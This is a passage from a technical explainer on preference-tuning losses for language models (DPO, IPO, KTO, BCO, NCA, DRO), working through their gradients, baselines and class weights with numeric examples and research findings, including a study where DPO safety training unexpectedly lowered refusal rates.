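Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can raise the score of "Yes" because of how the model scores words. It represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next word as another, and a word's score is the inner product of the two. The training moves the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. In an invented example with one dimension for yes against no and one for emphasis, "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). The text vector then moves in the direction (0.2, −1), because the subtraction removes nearly all of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share. A step of that size changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, of "No" by −0.2 and of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes"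 gains on both.

In longer responses, similarity also depends on the vectors for the text at each position. The researchers derived a measure of it called the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle \sum_k \mathbf h_{w,k},\ \sum_{k}\mathbf h_{l,k}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k \mathbf h_{w,k}\Big\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf h_{w,k}$ is the model's vector for the prompt and the chosen response up to position $k$, and $\mathbf h_{l,k}$ is the same for the rejected response. A higher score means a more similar pair. To test it, they sorted UltraFeedback by CHES score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the order. The higher the group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. In the groups with low scores, it rose. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall.

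The most worrying result came from safety training meant only to make models refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a small reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs cut the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate on held-out prompts fell similarly. For Gemma-2B-IT, the training-set rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so DPO mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and probability moved to compliant answers.

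Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO improves models on general benchmarks. But the training loss won't show whether it is harmless. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model's responses win against a competitor's. An update can widen the gap between two recorded responses while moving probability to a bad response that isn't in the dataset, which lowers the loss but makes the model worse. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

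### Repairs

The simplest fix is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop, but discarding the similar pairs worked better and increased refusals more.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) goes further in the same direction and drops the reference model. Its loss has an SFT term for the chosen response and a penalty that grows steeply when the probability of a token in the rejected response becomes very low. The idea behind the penalty is that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them without limit damages the model's general ability to write. A third term widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities and drops to zero once the gap reaches 1.5, when the chosen response is about 4.5 times as likely as the rejected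 one. Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and report better results than with DPO on two chat benchmarks. They used one random seed and one fixed setting of $\beta$ for DPO, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with more careful tuning.

An SFT term raises the probability of the chosen response as though it were good, but the comparison only records that it was better than the rejected one. On the harder prompt, where even A contains a serious error, the term still makes A more likely.

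Guo and colleagues avoid this with a method called PRO. They show that the DPO loss is equivalent to a sum of two parts, one that depends on the labels and one that only keeps the policy near the reference model. In standard DPO, the second part covers only the responses in the dataset. PRO extends it to all other responses by treating them as one large response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This probability was 40% and 94% for the two policies above and would be 50% under the reference model, so the PRO loss differs between the two policies even though the DPO loss was the same.

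In practice, any particular long response has a tiny probability, so the remainder's probability is very close to 1 under both models and its log-ratio is close to zero. Comparing a labelled response with the remainder therefore amounts to comparing that response's log-ratio with zero. As a result, PRO restrains each labelled response separately and is no longer a purely pairwise loss. Guo and colleagues report results comparable to DPO's or better. They also prove that any optimal solution of their loss, if one exists, fixes the absolute probabilities of labelled responses. Whether one exists depends on the settings.

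### IPO and the finite target gap

The weight in DPO's gradient never reaches zero on a pair with a single label. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one annotator compares B and C and picks B, B's observed win rate is 100%, although its true probability of winning is 62%. Under Bradley-Terry, a win rate of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then never generates C, whatever $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair. Adding annotators helps less than one might expect when the gap is large, because ten annotators comparing A with D would all choose A about 62% of the time, which again gives an observed win rate of 100%.

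Each pair normally has one label. Zephyr's training data, for instance, had one pair per prompt, so every rejected response lost its only comparison. The training loss on such data is lowest when the model gives each rejected response a probability of zero. Developers prevent this by stopping training early, usually after one to three passes through the data. In practice, then, the length of training partly controls how far the model moves from the reference model, which $\beta$ is supposed to control.

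Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model suffers less from this, because reward models in practice underfit and never reach infinite differences. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise calls the learned reward an important source of regularization, which DPO loses.

The alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes the quantity to maximize. Under DPO's objective, raising a win probability from 0.95 to 0.98 is worth about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73, because both are about one point of reward. IPO maximizes the average win probability itself, minus the same KL penalty with a coefficient $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. A win probability can't exceed 1, so no response can be worth an infinite amount. The resulting loss for one pair is

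$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The gap between the log-ratios now has a target of $1/(2\tau)$, and overshooting raises the loss as much as falling short. With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the target is 5, and the losses compare like this:

| Gap between log-ratios | DPO loss | IPO loss |
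|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 225 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2,025 |

(The sizes of the two losses aren't comparable, but the directions are.)

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems with no language model. One problem had three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, and one label for each pair: *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *a* over *c*. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always chose *a*, however strong the penalty was. The IPO policy stayed near the reference model when $\tau$ was large and moved towards *a* as $\tau$ shrank. This confirms the theory when training runs long enough to reach the minimum. It doesn't establish that IPO produces better language models, and the authors left that test to future work.

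IPO also has limits. It sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes A ≻ D and B ≻ C toward equal gaps when each has a single label. The target is also measured from the reference model, which may favor the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can then reach zero IPO loss and still rank the pair wrongly. If the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a policy that meets a target of 5 still makes it about seven times as likely.

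IPO also does not stop both probabilities from falling. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not the probability of either one. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-word experiments with IPO and found similar displacement.

With unlimited data and annotators who fit Bradley-Terry, DPO's best policy is the same however the pairs were sampled. IPO's solution, however, depends explicitly on the sampling strategy as well as on the reference model, which is why *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses it to study sampling. In the example, with $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model, suppose all four responses are equally likely to appear in comparisons. A then wins 75% of the time on average and B 57%, and IPO's best policy produces A about six times as often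 as B. If nearly every sampled response were D, which both usually beat, their win rates would be closer, at 95% and 88%, and the policy would produce A only about twice as often as B.

### Building pairs for DPO

DPO's labels must compare two responses to the same prompt, or $Z(x)$ doesn't cancel. The experiments also support two less strict requirements, that the responses really differ in quality and that they resemble the policy's own outputs.

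Near-ties are a problem partly because their labels are unreliable. An annotator who follows Bradley-Terry picks C over B 38% of the time, and DPO then pushes B down as firmly as it would have pushed C. Near-ties can also cause displacement, as in the refusal experiment, even when the label is right. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Most pairs in the dataset had two refusals or two compliant answers, and these made up most of the discarded pairs, so a more varied dataset may not need such heavy filtering. The length adjustment matters because raw CHES scores tend to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one, so filtering on them would favour long chosen responses.

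Zhang and Ranganath give a theoretical reason to look for differences between responses, though their result applies to a simpler method, fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. They prove that the fine-tuned model's win rate over the original is 50% plus twice the variance, within each prompt, of the responses' average chances of winning. If all of a model's responses are equally good, this training doesn't raise the win rate above 50%. For the four example responses, sampled equally often, the formula gives a win rate of about 58%.

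Preference pairs should preferably come from the policy's own responses, because the policy learns little from a rejected response it would never write, yet such a pair still starts with a weight of 0.5. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model. When a dataset came from another model, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the dataset's chosen responses so that it would at least resemble the source.

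Theorists describe the same requirement as *coverage*, which compares how often a policy writes a response with how often that response appears in the data. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a theorem that DPO and IPO need good coverage for every policy that training might reach. Reinforcement learning needs it only for the best policy, because it generates new responses during training. A fixed dataset is unlikely to meet the stricter condition for a language model. Zhang and Ranganath note that sampling from the policy before training doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy then changes. One remedy in the survey is iterative DPO, which alternates between training and collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Another keeps the recorded pairs but adds a KL penalty computed on new responses, which need no labels.

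The two requirements can conflict. The refusal pairs came from the models that Razin and colleagues were training, and they were harmful because a model that usually refuses will usually refuse twice. When the researchers instead used responses from a varied set of other models, labeled by people, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates didn't drop. In that experiment, clear differences seem to have mattered more than the source of the responses, although the human labels may have helped too. A developer who wants clearly different responses from the current policy could sample more than two per prompt and pair two that clearly differ, but this takes more generation and judging for each pair kept.

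## Desirable and undesirable labels and the KTO loss

Many labels come from cases where a prompt has only one response, such as when a user gives an answer a thumbs-up or a safety filter flags a reply. DPO can't use these labels because it needs a second response to cancel the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$. It also can't use two responses to one prompt if both got the same label. A pointwise loss can use all of these labels, but it needs a *baseline*, a level to measure each response's log-ratio against in place of a second response.

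### Why a single response needs a baseline

The most direct pointwise counterpart of DPO comes from Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *ULMA*, who wanted to train on a red-teaming dataset in which each prompt has only one response. They assume that an annotator calls a response desirable with probability $\sigma(r(x,y))$. In the four-response example, this would be 88% for A, with a reward of 2.0, and 27% for D, with a reward of −1.0. Substituting DPO's expression for the reward, with $\hat r_\theta$ again for the implicit reward, gives

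$$P(\text{desirable}\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)\big).$$

Because $\beta\log Z(x)$ remains, a thumbs-up may mean that the policy should write this response more often, or only that the prompt is easy and most answers to it are good.

Dropping the term doesn't work. With $\beta = 1$, training would then push each log-ratio towards the reward. The reference model gives A a probability of 25% on the first prompt, and A would have to become $e^{2}$, or 7.4, times as likely. Its probability would then be about 185%, which is impossible. On the harder prompt, where every reward is 3 lower, the log-ratios would be −1.0, −2.0, −2.5 and −4.0. The four responses would then have a total probability of only 15%, and the other 85% would go to responses that nobody has judged. To reach the best policy, which has the same log-ratios on both prompts, the loss would need the value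 of $\log Z$ for each prompt.

Lowering the probability of all four responses to the harder prompt may be correct. If every recorded answer is bad, a policy that can write something better should move away from all of them, but the labels don't show whether the policy can.

### The KTO loss step by step

KTO doesn't try to estimate $Z(x)$. It compares each response's log-ratio with the policy's average log-ratio, in four steps.

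First, compute the labelled response's log-ratio, $\ell_\theta(x,y)$.

The second step is to find the *reference point* $z_0$. Log-ratios above $z_0$ count as gains and those below it as losses. In theory, $z_0$ is the policy's average log-ratio on the prompt, which is the KL divergence in the shared objective.

Third, turn the distance from the reference point into a value between 0 and a class weight, $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones:

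$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The fourth step is to subtract the value from the class weight, which gives the loss $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, and average the loss over the dataset. For a desirable response with a log-ratio of 15, a reference point of 5, $\beta = 0.1$ and a class weight of 1, the value is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$ and the loss is 0.27. Raising that response's probability lowers the loss, whereas raising an undesirable response's probability increases it.

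Computing the true $z_0$ would mean sampling new responses from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore estimate it from the responses already in the batch, after moving each one to the wrong prompt:

$$\hat z_0=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_{i+1})\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1.$$

In a batch of three, the policy might score an answer about tax deadlines as a reply to a request for a pancake recipe, a poem as a reply to the tax question, and the recipe as a reply to the request for a poem. If the three log-ratios are −0.5, 0.2 and 1.5, the reference point for all three training examples is their average, 0.4. If the average is negative, the reference point is zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

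The mismatch is deliberate, because people often picked the labelled responses for being clearly good or clearly bad, so their log-ratios on their own prompts tend to be extreme. On the wrong prompt, a response's log-ratio mostly reflects how much more likely training has made that kind of text in general. Suppose training makes the policy more likely to write bulleted lists whatever the question. The log-ratios of desirable responses with lists rise, but so do the log-ratios of mismatched responses with lists, so $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly falls. To lower the loss much, the policy has to raise a desirable response's log-ratio more on its own prompt than on other prompts.

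The estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, and all the prompts in a batch share it. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing gradients, so no step changes the policy in order to move the reference point. When the reference model has already had SFT on the desirable responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so developers can set it to zero to save computation. Otherwise, fixing it at zero seems to hurt performance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on UltraFeedback lost 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 3.6 points on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard.

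Since $z_0$ isn't an estimate of $Z(x)$, KTO doesn't generally train toward the best policy of the shared objective. In the example, that policy's average log-ratio is 0.37 on both prompts. Its log-ratio for response B is −0.11, which is below the reference point, but B is labelled "desirable" on the first prompt, so KTO would keep raising B's log-ratio past −0.11.

The default $\beta$ is 0.1, as in DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for a model already fine-tuned on the same data and 0.1 to 0.5 for a strong reference model. The best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they found performance more sensitive to learning rate than to any other setting. A batch must hold at least two examples because KTO also pairs responses with prompts from other examples in the batch.

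### A uniform shift under DPO and KTO

The reference point makes KTO sensitive to changes that leave DPO's loss untouched. Set $\beta = 1$, $z_0 = 0$ and both class weights to 1, and suppose that the chosen response in a pair has a log-ratio of 1 and the rejected one −1. Now lower both log-ratios by 3, so that each response becomes about 20 times less likely:

| Log-ratios | DPO loss | KTO, chosen | KTO, rejected | KTO, sum |
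|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.127 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.538 |
| −2 and −4 | 0.127 | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.899 |

The shift doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the gap of 2. It raises the KTO loss because the chosen response falls from above the reference point to below it, which adds more to the loss than the rejected response's further fall removes. The shift also changes the KTO gradient, which at first pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force. After the shift, the upward push is about six times as strong as the downward push. The reference point can't fall with the two responses because $\hat z_0$ never goes below zero.

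This works against the displacement that Razin and colleagues found with DPO but doesn't rule it out, because both pushes weaken far from the reference point. If the two log-ratios fell by 10 instead of 3, the push to restore the chosen response would be about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that when the learning rate is too high, the log-ratios of both desirable and undesirable responses decline.

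### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The names in KTO's title belong to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as their current wealth. In the 1992 version of the theory, the felt value of an outcome $z$ is

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z\ge z_0,\\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z<z_0,\end{cases}$$

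with the median values from their experiments. The exponent makes sensitivity diminish, so winning $200 feels less than twice as good as winning $100. The factor of 2.25 is *loss aversion*, which makes losing $100 feel more than twice as bad as winning $100 feels good.

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and its diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses, but measures them in log-ratios instead of dollars. It replaces the theory's power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function. It also drops the part about how people misjudge probabilities, because someone reading one response doesn't see the probabilities of all the others.

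Of the ideas KTO takes from prospect theory, loss aversion changes the most. Prospect theory applies the factor of 2.25 to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO sets the weight by label, so a desirable response keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even while its log-ratio is below $z_0$. The weights for desirable and undesirable responses are both 1 by default, which means no loss aversion, and the recommended settings often give desirable responses more total weight than undesirable ones.

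DPO fits the same template if the rejected response's implicit reward serves as the reference point. Its value function, $\log\sigma$, is then concave everywhere, so sensitivity increases as losses grow. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a concave value function, scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. A linear value function reduced the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 6.1. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) applied KTO to image generators and tried concave, convex and S-shaped value functions. The S-shaped function, which KTO uses, worked best.

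These results support the shape of the function more than the psychology behind it. The original numbers come from choices about money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say people almost certainly judge text differently. The S-shape may help simply because it limits the influence of any single example.

### Why extreme examples have little effect

For one example, the size of KTO's training step is proportional to

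$$\lambda_y\,\beta\;\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),\qquad z=\ell_\theta(x,y)-z_0.$$

This is largest at the reference point and shrinks towards zero on both sides. The ordinary logistic loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, gives the following weights for a desirable response by comparison (leaving out the common factor $\beta$):

| $\beta z$ | KTO | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
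| −1 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The logistic loss and the KTO loss both give almost no weight to a desirable response once the policy strongly favours it. They differ when the policy has made a response labelled desirable much less likely. The logistic loss then gives the example almost the maximum weight, while KTO gives it almost none.

KTO's weighting is more useful when the label is wrong. Suppose an annotator accidentally clicks thumbs-up on an abusive reply, while hundreds of other labels mark similar replies as undesirable. As the policy learns from the other labels, this reply's log-ratio also falls, which gradually reduces the mistaken label's influence. This protection is absent at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and a wrong label has the same maximum weight as a right one.

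The same reply could also be correctly labelled but hard to learn from. A desirable medical answer might resemble many bad ones, and the policy needs such examples to learn the difference. KTO doesn't distinguish them from mislabelled ones, so it may underfit when good behaviour depends on rare exceptions. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. At $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio 40 below the reference point corresponds to the first row of the table, but at $\beta = 0.01$ its KTO figure is 0.24, close to the maximum.

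"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" concludes that DPO should work better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO on data with a lot of either. KTO matched or beat DPO in most of the paper's tests, which the paper attributes partly to noise in public datasets.

### Weights for unequal classes

In a set of comparisons, every chosen response comes with a rejected one. Binary labels have no such balance, because a good chatbot may collect mostly thumbs-up, and a safety filter may record only failures. Without correction, the larger class would dominate the loss. For $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the class weights so that

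$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32.$$

With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, $\lambda_U$ can stay at 1, and $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. This range comes from experiments rather than theory. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets, regardless of which class was smaller, and 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than writing excellent ones, the KTO paper suggests a ratio below 1.

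Li and colleagues instead controlled the balance between desirable and undesirable examples through sampling. They had 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images and drew from each class with a fixed probability during training.

To test how much imbalance KTO can tolerate, Ethayarajh and colleagues split comparisons into binary labels and randomly discarded a growing share of the desirable ones. At most, they discarded 90%, which left most undesirable responses without the preferred response from the same pair. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33, the Llama-7B model trained on this data still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. KTO's success therefore didn't depend on having both responses from each pair.

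The test is less demanding than it may seem. All the undesirable examples remained, so KTO still trained on 55% of the labels. The desirable examples were discarded at random, so those left were typical of the full set, whereas real users might praise only certain kinds of answer. DPO was also a fairly weak baseline at this model size, since in the same paper preference training gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over SFT alone.

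Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, found that imbalance hurts performance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a variant of KTO on about 13,500 labelled responses and removed examples from one class at a time, adjusting the weights to keep the two classes' total influence equal. Performance fell when either class shrank, and much more when the desirable class did. A larger weight preserves a class's share of the loss, but the model learns less from one good response counted ten times than from ten different ones.

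It is harder to say what undesirable examples add. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed all of them and used a $\beta$ of 0.01, KTO averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same responses. This makes sense because the loss then only raises the probability of desirable examples, and with such a low $\beta$ it does little to keep the model close to the reference model.

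### When annotators contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a theorem about annotators who disagree. Suppose that a share $p$ of them, more than half, prefers response $y_a$ to $y_b$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The trained policy's odds of $y_a$ over $y_b$ are then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}.$$

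With 60% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. DPO therefore ends up giving the minority's response the higher probability only if the reference model makes it more than about 58 times as likely as the majority's. This threshold rises steeply with the size of the majority, from about 1.5 times at 51% agreement to nearly 4,800 times at 70%. If the two class weights are equal, KTO trained on the same preferences split into binary labels raises the probability of $y_a$ relative to $y_b$ at every step, whatever the reference model's probabilities.

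A preference of 58 to 1 would be strong between two one-word answers, but it is unremarkable between long ones. An average difference of 1.4% in the probability of each token is enough to produce it over 300 tokens. The condition in the theorem is therefore probably common in real data.

The comparison isn't quite fair to DPO, however, because it sets DPO's final policy against the direction of KTO's next step. Starting from the reference model, DPO's steps also raise $y_a$ relative to $y_b$, until the odds have improved by a factor of 58. They stop there because a 60% majority implies a reward difference of only 0.41, which is too small to justify a larger departure under the KL penalty. KTO's steps in the same setting become smaller but never change direction, so with enough training $y_a$ takes all the probability, as it would even with a 51% majority.

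Following the majority is better if the 40% made mistakes, but if they have different tastes, KTO trains the policy to disregard them. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that many theories of fairness would reject settling disagreements in favour of the majority.

### Other baselines

*Binary classifier optimization* (BCO) keeps the ordinary logistic loss and changes the baseline. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down. They prove that for any pair, and any baseline $\delta$, the classifier's loss is higher than DPO's:

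$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\;<\;-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_l),$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Reducing the right-hand side therefore also limits the DPO loss, although each term on the right contains only one response. The two sides are closest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. Without pairs, the midpoint for each prompt is unknown, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average reward of all thumbs-up examples and that of all thumbs-down examples.

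For the log-ratios of 1 and −1, with $\beta = 1$, the midpoint is 0 and the BCO loss is 0.627. After the fall to −2 and −4, the loss would be 2.145 if $\delta$ stayed at 0. But if every response in the dataset has fallen by 3, $\delta$ moves to −3 and the loss returns to 0.627. The moving baseline keeps BCO close to DPO, but also makes it partly insensitive to falling probabilities, as DPO is. In tests on paired data, adding the baseline improved the plain classifier on two datasets and with two models, and BCO performed about as well as KTO. This result is hard to reconcile with the 11-point drop on GSM8K when Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic loss. Their experiment used a different baseline and different tests, so it isn't clear that one loss shape is better in general.

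Jung and colleagues also address a problem that KTO's class weights don't. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down from coding prompts. The loss could then fall simply because the policy raises the probability of all its responses to writing prompts and lowers the probability of all its responses to coding prompts. BCO trains a small classifier to estimate the chance that a prompt belongs to the thumbs-up data, and weights each thumbs-down example by the corresponding odds. A thumbs-down on a writing prompt with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4, while one on a coding prompt with a 20% chance gets 0.25. This makes the bad examples resemble the good ones in subject, but the policy learns less from its failures in coding, where it fails most. Jung and colleagues report that BCO did best on three datasets with mismatched prompts.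 The labels in these datasets were artificial, with an UltraFeedback score of 5 counted as good and anything lower as bad.

Jindal and colleagues use the batch's average log-ratio as the baseline, with each response paired with its own prompt. Their model is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its exact probabilities are impractical to compute, and estimating them for mismatched pairs would add a lot of computation. Using the batch average instead of no baseline raised the win rate against the original model by 5.3 to 9.3 points in three settings. Like BCO's midpoint, the average falls when all the log-ratios fall, because it has no floor at zero.

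A third approach estimates $Z(x)$ directly. In *noise-contrastive alignment* (NCA), Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, train the policy to guess whether a response came from the best policy or from the reference model. For response A in the running example, the right answer is 71% for the best policy, because it writes A 61% of the time and the reference model 25%. With $K$ scored responses to a prompt, NCA first turns the scores into weights $w_i$ that add up to one. Each weight is proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences in score count. The loss is then

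$$-\sum_{i}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big],$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward of response $i$. The first term pushes each response up in proportion to its weight, and the second pushes them all down equally. With $\alpha = 1$, the upward weights for A, B, C and D are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, against a downward weight of 0.25 for each. Training therefore starts by raising A, lowering B slightly and lowering C and D more. It has a finite target for each response, which for A is an implicit reward of 0.89, exactly as in the best policy.

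NCA can also train on a single pair. The chosen response's target is then $\log 2$, or 0.69, which is above zero, so the chosen response should end up more likely than it was under the reference model. Chen and colleagues report that NCA stopped the probability of chosen responses from falling, and that this helped most in mathematics and coding. But NCA doesn't solve the problem of prompts with one response. With $K = 1$, the upward and downward weights are both 1 whatever the score, so the label has no effect. NCA also doesn't use the prompt offset, since lowering all four scores by 3 leaves every weight unchanged.

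Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) is designed for one scored response per prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) describes training a second network, the *value function*, alongside the policy. Its output replaces $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the sum of the value and the scaled log-ratio should match the recorded score. In the example, the network would learn 1.11 for the first prompt and −1.89 for the harder one, and A's log-ratio would be 0.89 on both. A prompt's value can't be determined from a single response, so the network has to generalize from similar prompts, and errors in its estimates carry over to the policy. DRO's drawback is the need to train this second network, which worked best when it shared no parameters with the policy. The researchers also found that using one value for a whole batch hurt performance. KTO also shares $\hat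 z_0$ across a batch, but the result doesn't necessarily apply to a different loss.

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) also trains a value network, but treats a response as a series of steps. It can therefore use scores for parts of a response, such as individual steps in a proof.

An older reinforcement learning loss can also work. Before developing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then trained on the fixed dataset with the clipped loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 4 times its original level or lower it below a quarter of that level. This method matched DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was unstable and sensitive to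 its settings. The result suggested to them that a good-or-bad signal might be enough with a suitable loss.

### Training on naturally unpaired labels

Most of the evidence for pointwise losses comes from data that began as pairs. Li and colleagues labelled an image desirable if it had won at least one comparison. Jindal and colleagues used two datasets, UltraFeedback with its pairs split and a converted version of a dataset made for DPO.

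Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, had labels that could not have been pairs. They asked Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason at length before answering, factual questions with its reasoning switched on and off. If the model was right only with reasoning, they labelled the reasoning desirable. If it was right only without reasoning, they labelled the reasoning undesirable. Each question could give one label or the other but not both, so there was never a good and a bad piece of reasoning to compare. After filtering, they had 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable examples. They estimated $z_0$ with a moving average and trained three models, with these accuracies on two sets of questions, NQ-Open and SciQ:

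| Model | Before training (NQ-Open / SciQ) | SFT | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.10 / 67.1 | 34.43 / 68.2 | 35.48 / 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.92 / 68.4 | 28.45 / 65.8 | 29.20 / 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.85 / 13.6 | 10.94 / 36.1 | 8.45 / 28.5 |

KTO beat SFT by about a point on both Qwen models, but it left the smaller one worse than before training. SFT did clearly better on the DeepSeek model, perhaps partly because the labelled reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, and a weak model can gain a lot from imitating a stronger one. Plain KTO applies a response's label to every token equally, although a binary label on a long response doesn't show which part made it good or bad. Wang and colleagues got better results on all three models by changing KTO's log-ratio to give more weight to steps that followed a pattern typical of good or bad reasoning, such as moving from recalling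 a fact to checking it. This raised Qwen3-8B to 37.34 and 70.7.

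## Ranked lists and listwise losses

When an annotator ranks several responses to one prompt, the usual way to turn the ranking into a loss is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response in the list, then the best of those that remain, and continues until only one is left. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e$ raised to its reward. The ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ then has the probability

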